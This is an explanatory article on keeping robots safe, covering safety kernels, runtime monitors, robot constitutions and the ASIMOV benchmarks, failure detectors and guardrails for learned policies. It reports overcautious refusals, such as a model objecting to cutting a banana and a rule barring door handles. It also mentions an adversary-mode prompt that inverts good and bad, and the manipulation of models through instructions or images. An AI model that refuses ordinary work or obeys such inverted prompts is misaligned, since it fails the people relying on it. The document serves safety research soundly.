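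The fence makes the rule sufficient. If the arm takes half a second to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the fence has to stand at least that distance plus an arm's length from anything the robot can reach. Another rule protects a person who is still inside when a colleague shuts the gate. The robot restarts only when somebody presses a button outside the fence, at a spot with a view of the whole cell. Neither rule requires the software to work out where people are or what they will do next.

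### What a small kernel can guarantee

Computer security offers a model for robots that work without safety fences. Operating systems are too large to verify, so designers of secure systems route every request for data through a security kernel, a small program that refuses unauthorised requests. *Kernels for Safety?* (Rushby, 1989) asks whether a kernel could also guarantee safety, and concludes that it can rigorously guarantee that certain faults of commission will not occur. A fault of commission is a harmful action, such as opening the gripper above somebody's foot, whereas a fault of omission is a failure to do something necessary, such as braking.

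Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, tried the idea on traffic lights and set out two conditions for a kernel to enforce a rule:

- The kernel controls every variable in the rule.
- Nothing that happens outside the kernel can make the rule false.

In symbols, a rule P has to satisfy

∀α ∈ op*: P(α)

where op is the set of all operations inside and outside the kernel, and α is any sequence of them. Designers of security kernels even assume that a malicious adversary wrote the rest of the software.

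Even a traffic light controller can have more than 10 megabytes of source code, because it handles road sensors, network messages and emergency vehicles as well as the lights. Ammann's kernel has seven operations and enforces four rules. At least one of any two conflicting directions must have a red light. A light can leave red only after the conflicting lights have been red for a set time. A yellow light must stay yellow for a time that a traffic engineer sets between 3 and 25.5 seconds. After an error, the lights must flash for a minimum period before normal operation resumes.

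The rest of the software can change a light only by calling the kernel, which checks the rules first. To prove the yellow rule, Ammann only had to examine the one operation that turns a yellow light red, because no other operation can break the rule. The proof therefore covers every possible order of requests, including those caused by bugs. In an earlier example program by Nancy Leveson and colleagues, one sequence of events turned the north–south light from green to red with no yellow in between. The kernel would have refused that request.

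Ammann left the minimum green-light time out of the kernel's rules. Traffic standards set this minimum, but an ambulance may need the green to end early, so enforcing the minimum without exception would do more harm than good.

Even a perfect kernel cannot prevent every hazard at a junction. It cannot make drivers stop at a red light. A short circuit can also turn on two conflicting green lights when every command was correct, so traffic lights have a separate hardware unit that monitors the signals themselves.

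Later work found similar limits. In *A Safety Kernel Architecture* (1994), Wika and Knight drew on their experience with an experimental neurosurgical device. Wika's *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* added a case study of a university reactor and concluded that a kernel can enforce a significant set of rules, those "directly related to device operation".

### "Never injure a person" as a kernel rule

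The box carrier's rule "never open the gripper while driving" meets both of Ammann's conditions. If every command to the gripper and the wheels has to pass through the kernel, the rule holds whatever the learned policy outputs.

The rule "Never injure a person" meets neither condition. The kernel controls the carrier's motors but not the worker's movements, so a worker could still be injured by walking into the corner of a box that the carrier is holding still. The kernel also can't detect whether an injury has happened, because a force sensor measures only force and a bruise may not appear until the next day.

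Engineers therefore replace the rule with one that a kernel can enforce.

| Rule | What the kernel does not control | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never injure a person | Injury; the person's movements | No |
| Never touch a person | The person's movements | No |
| Never move within a set distance of a person | The person's movements | No |
| Never command anything but braking while the scanner reports a person within a set distance | Nothing | Yes |

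The last rule is enforceable because it concerns only commands and scanner reports. But it is also the furthest from what people care about, because the carrier can obey it and still run over a worker the scanner misses. Some hazards have no enforceable substitute rule, which is why the monitor on the KUKA robot could enforce only seven of its 13 invariants.

Other harms come from failing to act. A kernel that only refuses commands cannot make a stopped arm back off from a trapped hand. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, notes that the security community developed kernels while the nuclear industry uses protection systems, which act on their own, for example to shut down an overheating reactor. Robots need both, but the guarantee for an action is weaker than the guarantee for a refusal because the action also depends on motors, brakes and power.

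### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists define the difference between forbidding and requiring precisely. They call the sequence of everything that happens a run, and a set of acceptable runs a property. A run satisfies a safety property if no "bad thing" ever happens in it, and a liveness property if some "good thing" eventually does.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave both ideas formal definitions in the 1980s. As Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, restate the first, P is a safety property if, for every run σ,

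σ ∉ P → ∃i ∀τ: σ[i]τ ∉ P

where σ[i] is the first i steps of σ and τ is any continuation. Every unacceptable run goes wrong at some definite step, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. If the carrier opens its gripper while driving, the run is unacceptable from that step on.

P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β that makes the whole run acceptable:

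∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

"A trapped hand eventually comes free" is a liveness property. No observer can ever identify the step at which a run violated it, because however long the hand has been stuck, it could still come free later. The "eventually stopped" formula that Benjumea and colleagues checked has the same weakness.

The terms "safety property" and "liveness property" don't match everyday usage. "No box ever reaches bench three" is a safety property even though it protects nobody, and a rule about freeing a trapped hand can be a liveness property even though it protects someone from injury.

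### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps taken so far. Because the program might end at any moment, the monitor must reject any beginning that would be unacceptable by itself, even if a later step would have corrected the problem. It must also reject every bad run after a finite number of steps. Only safety properties meet these conditions, so these monitors cannot enforce any other kind of rule.

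A monitor can't enforce every safety property by halting the robot, though. Suppose a trapped hand must come free within half a second. The deadline makes this a safety property, because if the hand is still trapped after half a second, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. But a monitor can't stop time from passing, and halting the arm guarantees a violation by keeping the hand trapped.

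Basin and colleagues generalise this point by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor that works by halting the system can enforce a rule only if the actions it cannot prevent never break the rule. In their example, a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking logins, but it cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request" because it cannot stop the clock before the deadline passes.

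A robot can detect a person's movements but can't prevent them. "Never touch a person" is therefore unenforceable, even though it is a safety property in the formal sense, because a worker may walk into the robot. Better hardware can sometimes make a rule enforceable. If a gate has only a switch, the stop circuit can detect that somebody is opening it but can't prevent it, so the arm may keep moving for half a second with the gate open. If a lock holds the gate shut until the arm has stopped, the rule "no motion while the gate is open" holds exactly.

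Schneider's analysis also assumes that the monitor can stop its target from taking any further steps, as it can by terminating a program. But a robot keeps rolling while it brakes, so its monitor has to test the next state.

Monitors that insert their own actions, as a fallback controller does, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, but the guarantee depends on those actions working.

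Schneider showed that several halting monitors running side by side enforce all their rules at once, which is encouraging for short lists of rules. The rules don't conflict because a robot can obey any number of prohibitions by doing nothing. Conflicts begin when a rule requires the robot to act.

### Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared in the 1942 story *Runaround*, combine prohibitions with duties. A robot must not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

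*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells the story of Speedy, a robot ordered to fetch fuel on Mercury that senses danger to itself at the source. Its duties to obey and to survive cancel out, and it runs in circles until a human deliberately approaches the same danger, which triggers the First Law. Brooks's robot Allen got stuck in front of a wall for much the same reason.

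Asimov's First Law can conflict with itself. A robot surgeon has to cut the patient, which injures a human being, but refusing to operate allows the patient to come to harm.

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni treated the First Law as an engineering problem in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), a paper about software agents. They asked how to define harm formally, how an agent could avoid it without endless computation, and what the agent should do when its task conflicts with the law. Their partial answer was to give the agent's planner some conditions that it must never disturb and others that it may disturb temporarily but must restore before it finishes. The box carrier might be forbidden to block a fire exit but allowed to move a trolley out of its way if it put the trolley back. This method protects only the conditions that somebody has thought to list.

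Robin Murphy and David Woods argued in *Beyond Asimov* (2009) that responsibility belongs with the people who deploy robots. Their alternative to Asimov's first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their second law requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. Their third allows a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it can hand over control smoothly. These laws seem more useful for a factory than Asimov's, because an employer, unlike a robot, can be held to a duty.

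### Safety belongs to the whole system

Ammann writes that safety is "purely a system property" and that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. Leveson has argued for decades that accidents often arise from interactions between components that each work as specified.

Suppose the box carrier stops for a worker just behind a blind corner. A forklift driver comes round the corner, swerves to avoid the carrier and hits somebody else. The carrier has followed every rule about its own speed, distance and gripper. Preventing the accident would have required changing the layout of the aisle or keeping forklifts out of it.

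Small changes outside the software can also invalidate a rule. If somebody moves a rack and it blocks part of the scanner's field, the carrier will still brake for every person the scanner detects, but the scanner will detect fewer people. Proving that the kernel enforces its rules is therefore only part of the work. Ammann calls deriving the right rules crucial but does not cover it in the paper.

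### Harm that depends on context

Some harms are hard to express in speeds, forces and distances. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physical safety filter cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous. The box carrier could pass a worker a box cutter blade first while staying within every limit on speed and force. A rule against holding blades near people would prevent that, but it would also prevent the carrier from offering the cutter handle first, even if the worker needs it.

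A soft toy on a hot stove, another of their examples, is harder still. The robot puts the toy down gently and moves away, and the fire starts when the robot is no longer doing anything. An engineer could write a rule about toys and stoves, but a home with 300 objects and 50 places to put them has 15,000 such pairs, and whether a pair is safe can depend on the circumstances. Sermanet and colleagues note that a robot demolishing a wooden structure may pick up a chainsaw to cut off a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the dinner table should not.

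### Robot constitutions

Roboticists who were asked about Asimov's laws in 2009 objected that nobody knew how to turn laws written in English into a program. Language models have removed that obstacle because they can check an instruction against rules in plain English. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind call such a set of rules a constitution and place it at the start of the model's prompt.

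Most of the constitutions were generated from images of ordinary homes and offices, taken from videos that robots and people had recorded. A model proposed a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote instructions with good and bad outcomes for that scene, along with rules against the bad outcomes. One of the rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

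The model could also amend a rule, up to ten times, by generating a situation in which the rule gives the wrong result and rewording the rule to handle it. Amending Asimov's First Law this way replaced the absolute ban on injury with the aim of minimising harm, which would allow the surgery.

Their ASIMOV benchmark combines the edited images with scenes based on US hospital injury reports and with ethical dilemmas. For each instruction, the model decides whether it breaks the constitution, and the score is how often the verdict matches people's judgement. In a harsher version, called adversary mode, the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution strictly. These are some of the scores for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

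| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 rules generated from images | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| The same 128 rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In normal mode, the rules made little difference to the score. The model scored about four points more with a constitution as long as a short novel than with none, and it scored 86.3% with only the rule "Do no harm". Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that such results may reflect the model's own judgement more than the rules.

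A longer constitution helps when the model's judgement is corrupt. A vague rule relies on the model's idea of harm, whereas a rule against leaving a fenced area has the same meaning whether the model is good or bad. The result without a constitution is not a fair comparison in adversary mode, because the model had no rules to obey. Amending a constitution did not always help, since Asimov's laws scored worse after amendment in both modes.

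Even with the best constitution in the table, the model misjudged about one in eight instructions in normal mode. Many of the test cases are deliberately difficult, so the error rate in ordinary work should be lower. But some mistakes were about simple things. In a live test over a video call, the model objected to cutting a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. One generated rule forbade touching door handles without adult supervision, which would stop a delivery robot at any closed door, although a hospital might want such a rule.

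### When the rules are exact

Rules can pose problems besides vague wording. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark that includes exact rules about the robot's own body. One rule limits each arm to 10 kilograms, requires both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kilograms, and forbids lifting anything heavier. Given a picture, the model has to point to the objects the robot may lift.

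Models available in September 2025 broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of the 164 cases. The models had to judge weight, material or grip from a picture, and the leading ones failed most often on rules about the shape and type of the gripper. A rule in a prompt is also only an input, so the model can still point at a forbidden object, whereas the traffic light kernel does not carry out a forbidden request.

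Jindal and colleagues reduced the problem by training a model on 200 examples that list every object and mark each as allowed or forbidden before giving an answer. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise violations. The resulting model broke the rules less often than any of the major models they had tested.

Models also recognised danger more accurately in writing than on video. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenes on average. On video, accuracy fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and the box carrier travels 1.1 metres in that time.

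Newer models do better. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 is Google DeepMind's safest robotics model yet at following constraints and detecting nearby people. Parada also introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. The box carrier's safety-rated scanner already does this, and engineers can calculate its failure rate. The model would be a poor substitute for the scanner but could usefully supplement it, for example by detecting a worker who leans into the aisle above the scanner's beam.

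### Many rules plus judgement

One reply to these difficulties is to write many rules and use a model to determine how they apply. Sermanet and colleagues defend a version of this. They accept that no constitution can be perfect and that interpreting rules takes common sense. But a written constitution gives different models a common standard, people can read and edit it, and the model can cite the rule behind each refusal. A hospital and a factory can each have their own. The argument is good within limits, and the approach covers the knife and the soft toy, which no kernel can.

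A constitution also lacks the kernel's main advantage, which is that Ammann's proof holds for any sequence of requests, even from a hostile program. A constitution works only as well as the model that interprets it. If the model that checks a command resembles the one that proposed it, they may both misjudge the same scene, much as separately written programs failed on the same inputs. Sermanet and colleagues suggest an independent "safety brain" that would check every command before it reached the robot's body, but they have not built the complete system.

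Few people in the field propose relying on judgement alone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Kim and colleagues argue for separate guardrail modules.

The most important factor is what the judging model is allowed to do. By Schneider's result, a model that can only refuse commands leaves the kernel's guarantees intact, however bad its judgement. Those guarantees no longer hold if the model can also lift the kernel's limits, for example after classifying a figure in the aisle as a shop-window dummy.

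Refusals can also cause problems. If the carrier checks 500 commands a day and the model wrongly refuses one in a hundred, the robot stops needlessly five times a day, which tempts workers to bypass the check. A refusal can also cause an injury. When the arm has trapped someone's hand, the command to back off should run without waiting for the model's check.

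## How are robots driven by learned models kept within safe limits?

A constitution guides a model that decides what a robot should do. In a vision-language-action model, the same network also produces the movements, so a wrong decision can reach the motors within a fraction of a second. Suppose the box carrier's manufacturer replaces its programmed routines with such a model, and workers instruct the carrier in their own words.

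### What changes when a network issues the motion

A learned policy has no readable program to check, and its behaviour is hard to predict. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) describes these policies as highly sensitive to an object's shape and position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Nobody knows exactly which conditions they handle well, and a change that a person would hardly notice can make them fail abruptly.

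Learned models can also make mistakes that look like competent work. A programmed robot that can't find its box usually reports an error and waits, but one driven by a learned policy may reach smoothly for the wrong object. Zhong, Liu and Wang point out in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) that a vision-language-action model outputs a batch of movements with no indication of whether they will hit something or complete the task.

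Learned models also make hazard analysis harder, because the analysis starts from diagrams of the robot's tasks, and analysts can't work through the deviations of a task that nobody has described yet. A worker could, for example, tell the carrier to clear a bench that holds a coffee cup, an open bottle of solvent and a running drill. Training data offer little help, since people very rarely have accidents while demonstrating tasks to robots. People can also manipulate a learned model through its instructions or camera images, so designers can't assume that its actions will serve its owner's aims.

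### Inside the model, outside it, or both

Kim and colleagues group approaches to robot safety by where the safety is built in. Some researchers want to train it into the model. The best argument for this is that rules and filters cover only the situations somebody thought of, while training can make a model more careful in every situation, including at a bench with a running drill on it. Training also reduces the number of dangerous commands that other mechanisms have to catch, but it doesn't eliminate them. If one task in 100,000 still produces a dangerous command, a fleet of a thousand robots that each do 200 tasks a day will produce two a day, and without another safeguard those commands will reach the motors.

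Other designs add a filter outside the model, as in the Simplex architecture, so that the filter's guarantee still holds whenever the model is retrained. Each filter covers only one kind of harm. For example, a barrier function does not stop a robot from handing someone a box cutter blade first, and a language model that recognises the blade cannot brake the arm in time. Software that infers what people want can make cooperation smoother, but it provides no safety guarantee.

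Kim and colleagues propose several independent guards. A monitoring layer assesses the outputs of perception, planning and control. A decision gate screens each plan before the robot carries it out, and either sends a bad plan back for replanning or prompts the user. An action gate checks every motion command and changes it when necessary. The guards should not share parameters or training objectives with the model they monitor, and should share as little training data as possible.

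The main example is a robot carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze with the pan in its gripper. In the proposed design, the monitoring layer turns the hazard into a distance, so the robot must keep 1 metre from the child instead of the 0.3 metres that would be enough to avoid a collision. The action gate can enforce this distance without any information about heat, by slowing the robot and steering it further away. If the monitoring layer fails to recognise that the pan is hot, the distance stays at 0.3 metres, which is no worse than having the action gate alone.

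Adding more gates leads to more needless stops. If each of three gates wrongly interrupts 2% of tasks, together they interrupt almost 6%. Kim and colleagues propose that the gates coordinate to reduce this problem. The decision gate could approve a risky plan on condition that the action gate can keep the required distance, and reject it only when that is impossible.

Independence is the harder problem, as they concede. Even models from different companies may have learned from much of the same data and so make the same mistakes. A guard without learned parts does not have this weakness, which is a good reason to give it final control. The hot pan example is also a thought experiment, and the published tests cover only individual guards, mostly in simulation.

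### Detecting a failing policy without examples of failure

Sentinel, Agia's detector for policy failures, needs only successful runs and a description of the task. Recorded failures would be ideal training data, but a new robot has few of them, and its future failures may look different.

It relies on the way many policies plan. Suppose a policy predicts its next 16 movements, carries out eight and then predicts 16 more. The second half of the old batch and the first half of the new one cover the same moments. On familiar ground they should roughly agree. If the policy first plans to pass a trolley on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, something is wrong. A single disagreement proves little, because the policy may have two good options and pick between them at random. Sentinel therefore draws many possible batches each time, measures how far the two sets of possibilities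 lie apart, and adds up the differences over the run:

η = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …

D is the statistical distance between consecutive predictions. The alarm sounds when η exceeds the level that 95% of the successful runs stayed below. For new runs of the same kind as those successful ones, this threshold should, in theory, limit false alarms to about 5%.

This check cannot detect a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that confidently puts the box on the wrong bench. For those cases, a vision-language model judges whether the robot is making progress, based on the video so far, the task description and the time limit.

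The experiments, first published in 2024, included two mobile arms closing a box in simulation and a real mobile robot pushing a chair under a table.

| Test | Detector | Failures detected | Successful runs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated box | Consistency check | 99% | 94% |
| Simulated box | GPT-4o on video | 77% | 91% |
| Simulated box | Both | 100% | 87% |
| Real chair | Variation in the policy's output (baseline) | 60% | 90% |
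| Real chair | Consistency check | 80% | 90% |
| Real chair | GPT-4o on video | 90% | 100% |
| Real chair | Both | 100% | 90% |

In other simulated tests, where the policy mostly stalled or drifted off, the consistency check found only 44% of the failures, while the two detectors together found 93%. The real-world test had ten successful and ten failed runs, so one run changes a rate by ten percentage points.

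Detectors that react to unfamiliar images did badly because they raised alarms even when the policy was succeeding. When the experimenters changed the size of the simulated box, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but three such detectors raised an alarm in every run. A robot that stopped for everything new would be useless in a factory that changes every week.

In the chair task, the combined alarm came after 9.6 seconds on average. Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them, so it could stop a carrier that is fumbling with a box but could not protect a worker in its path. At the 5% limit on false alarms, a carrier making 200 deliveries a day would stop needlessly about ten times a day.

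Later detectors need less computation. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) checks consistency using only movements that the policy has already generated, and combines this with a measure of how unusual the policy's internal signals are. It needs no failure data either. Another approach is to train a small extra network, called a probe, to recognise trouble in the policy's internal signals. *SAFECAST* (2026) does this and addresses the problem that the alarm threshold may no longer fit when conditions change. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more failures. *FailureSpot* (2026) varies the threshold during a run, because the score of a normal run also rises and falls. The threshold was set from successful runs on three tasks and tested on seven others.

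Detecting that a robot is failing is easier than identifying the type of failure. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a probe on a real robot identified the correct type in 54.3% of cases on tasks it had trained on, but in only 21.7% on new tasks, where guessing among the five types would give 20%. This limits how the robot can respond to an alarm. If its grip on a box is slipping, it should lower the box, but if someone's hand is caught underneath, it should lift the box. A robot that cannot tell these failures apart needs one response that is tolerable for both.

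### When the safety certificate is learned too

A barrier function learned by a neural network may be wrong in places, or become wrong when the floor or the load changes. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to monitor the network's output while the robot works.

Their certificate is a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. While the robot is in the safe region, B must not rise on average from one step to the next:

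E[B(next state)] ≤ B(present state)

If this holds everywhere, the chance that the robot ever leaves the safe region is at most the value of B at the start. For example, a run that starts where B is 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of becoming unsafe. If the average condition fails, this bound is no longer guaranteed.

The monitor tests the condition by betting against it. It starts with a score M of 1, and after each step it updates

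M ← M × (1 + λ × change in B)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses before it observes the change. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so the score cannot be expected to grow however cleverly the monitor bets. The probability that it ever reaches 10 is then at most 1 in 10. A designer who accepts false alarms in 10% of runs can therefore raise the alarm at 10.

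In the simplest betting rule, λ is 1/B, and the score is the current value of B divided by its starting value. A run that starts at 0.05 triggers the alarm when B reaches 0.5, but a run that starts at 0.2 would have to reach 2, twice the value that marks unsafe states. Cao and colleagues therefore adjust λ to the recent trend in B, betting more when it has been rising and nothing when it has been falling.

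The alarm was tested with π0.5 on three tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, that also appear in the simulated benchmark LIBERO. Six faults, including rotated motion commands and a constant push of up to 25 newtons, were each run from ten starting positions per task, for 180 runs in total. A run counted as unsafe if the hand left a predefined box-shaped region. When the alarm sounded, the arm stopped and its brakes locked.

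| Arrangement | Runs that left the box | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 46.1% | 6.7% |
| Protective stop at the alarm | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Policy corrected using the recorded runs | 0.6% | 56.1% |

The monitor took 0.43 milliseconds to check each step and raised no alarms in runs without a fault. Stopping the run on an alarm prevented 64 of 83 exits from the box. Many of the other 19 happened within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence, so a statistical test like this suits slow drift better than a sudden shove. The monitor also raised an alarm in 137 runs, although only 83 would have left the box, so it stopped at least 54 that would have stayed inside. This did little harm here, because the faults had already ruined most of those runs.

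The good result depends partly on the alarm setting. Cao and colleagues lowered the alarm level at the start of each run to catch exits from the box sooner. This raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard level, 22.2% of runs left the box.

### From a safety manual to a monitor

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) automatically translates chemistry laboratories' existing written safety rules into monitors. A fine-tuned language model turns each rule into a record with fixed fields. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the bleach ingredient, the record lists the two substances, the actions to check (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition that the target container must not already hold an incompatible substance, and the response (blocking the action). Ordinary software then converts the record into a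 check on every command. Because the language model runs before the robot moves, it cannot delay the motion or change the check partway through.

In simulation, unsafe events fell from 39.5% when an untrained version of the language model translated the monitors' rules to 23.8% when the complete LabGuard translator did. Needless interventions fell from 11.3% to 6.2%, and task success rose from 69.7% to 81.2%. The robots had monitors in both cases, so these figures do not measure the effect of adding monitors.

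A separate test replayed 70 dangerous and 30 harmless scenarios. With no monitors, 7 of the dangerous ones counted as caught.

| Source of the rules | Dangerous scenarios caught (of 70) | Harmless scenarios flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text matching | 34 | 9 |
| LabGuard's translator | 41 | 7 |
| Records written by people | 54 | 4 |

Even with perfect translation, the software missed 16 dangers, including the heat that a reaction gives off, because it had no type of check for them. The fixed fields make every monitor easy to inspect, but the software drops any hazard that fits none of the fields without warning the laboratory, so somebody should review the rules it rejects.

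Yang and colleagues also attached the monitors to ACT, a policy that learns from demonstrations, in the laboratory simulator LabUtopia. On its ordinary tasks, the monitors intervened in at most 0.5% of cases. In a pouring task with a deliberately weak policy, success rose from 10% to 40%, collisions fell from 1.9 to 0.5 per attempt, and the average attempt lengthened from 24.1 to 27.4 seconds. Most of the gain came from limits on workspace, joints and speed, which are not specific to chemistry.

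The simulator also reports the substance, volume and temperature in every container, so the monitor can always identify the beaker that holds the acid. A real laboratory does not supply this information, and a camera cannot distinguish hydrochloric acid from water. A real version would therefore depend on labels, records and people returning containers to the right place.

### A fixed shield around learned predictions

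Zhong and colleagues at a Chinese robotics company use a learned model to predict the results of possible actions, but do not let it decide which actions are safe. In each cycle, a policy and other planners propose up to 16 short batches of movements. The learned model estimates how far each batch would advance the task and how likely it is to cause a collision, then ranks the batches. A shield with no learned parts removes every batch that would hit a mapped obstacle, exceed a joint or speed limit, or leave the robot unable to stop safely afterwards. The robot carries out the beginning of the highest-ranked batch that remains. If none remains, it stops, backs up to an earlier safe state, plans again or calls for a person, in that order.

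A bad prediction can therefore make the robot choose a poor action, but only one the shield allows. This matters because the predictor is unreliable. It missed 14% of collisions on test data, with a warning threshold meant to miss 10%.

They ran 600 attempts per arrangement on the longer tasks in LIBERO.

| Arrangement | Collisions | Task success | Robot got stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
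| Policy alone | 18% | 54% | 12% | 0% |
| Simple one-step collision check | 11% | 53% | 14% | 6% |
| Full shield | 4% | 55% | 17% | 11% |
| Learned ranking, no shield | 9% | 59% | 10% | 0% |
| Ranking and full shield | 3% | 62% | 9% | 8% |

The shield accounted for most of the reduction in collisions, but it left the robot stuck more often, because a filter that only rejects actions does not help the robot find an alternative. Adding the ranking raised success from 55% to 62%, which is unlikely to be chance. The increase from 59% to 62% could be chance, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. Collisions alone are a poor measure. In their table, choosing at random from the actions that passed the shield led to fewer collisions than ranking without a shield (7% against 9%), but succeeded in only 31% of attempts.

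The simulated scenes contain no people. Zhong and colleagues list cases the shield's guarantee does not cover, including a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, and a person who steps into the arm's path after the check. The box carrier faces the last case every day, so its shield would have to repeat the check many times during each batch.

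### A slow judge and a fast loop

A small program can run many checks during a batch, but a large model is too slow to do so. The shield needed 14 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, while the learned ranking needed a median of 590 milliseconds and 870 milliseconds in the slowest 1% of cases. In Agia's tests, GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to judge a video. A current model might be faster, so the table below also includes a supervisor that needs one second.

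The carrier in the table rolls at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, as before. The last column gives the highest speed from which it could stop for a stationary worker half a metre ahead if the check were its only protection, ignoring sensor and brake delays.

| Check | Time to answer | Commands sent meanwhile at 500 Hz | Distance rolled meanwhile | Highest safe speed |
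|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | 0.014 s | 7 | 2 cm | 1.39 m/s |
| Learned ranking | 0.59 s | 295 | 89 cm | 0.66 m/s |
| Supervising model | 1 s | 500 | 1.5 m | 0.45 m/s |
| GPT-4o in Agia's tests | 14 s | 7,000 | 21 m | 0.04 m/s |

A supervisor that takes a second to respond can't prevent a collision at normal speed, however accurate it is. It can catch mistakes that exist before the movement begins, such as a plan to stack a box on a running drill, or that develop over many seconds, such as a delivery to the wrong bench. The shield can stop the arm before it hits someone's face, but it wouldn't stop the carrier from putting the box on the drill as long as the movement was gentle.

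Good scheduling keeps much of the delay from slowing the robot. The carrier takes 20 seconds to drive down a 30-metre aisle, so the supervisor has plenty of time to check the unloading plan before the arm moves. Zhong and colleagues never let the motion loop wait for the ranking. If no recent ranking is available, the robot continues with the policy and the shield, which makes it less skilled but leaves its protection unchanged. They also moved the ranking to a stronger computer on the local network, which cut the median delay to 165 milliseconds, although 0.4% of answers arrived too late to use. Kim and colleagues suggest making the action gate more cautious while the decision gate is still working. The carrier could, for example, roll at 0.45 metres per second until the answer arrives.

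A plan that was safe when the supervisor approved it may become unsafe if conditions change. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 simulated trials of a supervising layer that checks actions both before and during execution. Before execution, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other methods that filter at this stage did equally well. When conditions changed afterwards, those methods detected none of the resulting violations, while the supervising layer detected 61.3%. The share of trials in which the robot carried on unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2%.

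Some hazards develop within a second, too quickly for the slow model, and depend on meaning, which the fast check cannot judge. For example, a worker might reach for a tool just as the robot carrying it turns it blade first. The best defence is for the slow model to set the limits in advance, as with the hot pan, so that the fast check is already enforcing a wider distance when the worker reaches out.

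### Separate safety computers for humanoids

The fast check should also keep running when the computer that hosts the large model crashes. On 22 June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a safety system built around one module that contains both kinds of computer. According to NVIDIA, the module has a "safety island" that is physically isolated from the part that runs the neural networks and has its own processor, power, clocks and connections. NVIDIA rates it as capable of SIL 3, a grade in the general standard for safety electronics that allows the same rate of dangerous hardware failures as performance level (PL) e. Optional software divides the main processor into isolated parts, much as on the rover that Nesti and colleagues built.

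Amit Goel, who works on robotics at NVIDIA, told the Wall Street Journal in the report republished by Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" have to exchange information often. This is compatible with the independence Kim and colleagues want only if the exchange cannot weaken the safety brain.

Autonomous forklifts crawl or stop inside lorry trailers because their scanners treat the walls and cargo as obstacles. In an example design from NVIDIA, cameras mounted around the loading area feed a network that detects people. While the area is empty of people and the forklift is inside the trailer, the safety island switches off the forklift's own protective sensing. It switches the sensing back on if a worker enters the area, or if a separate monitor finds that a camera is blocked, the lights have gone out or the images look unlike the training data.

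Here a learned component can lift a limit as well as impose one. The monitor covers bad images, but the network could also miss a worker in a clear one, and the forklift's scanner would then be off. The camera system therefore has to be as dependable as the scanner it replaces. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept, but this checked the design and did not measure how often the finished system misses people.

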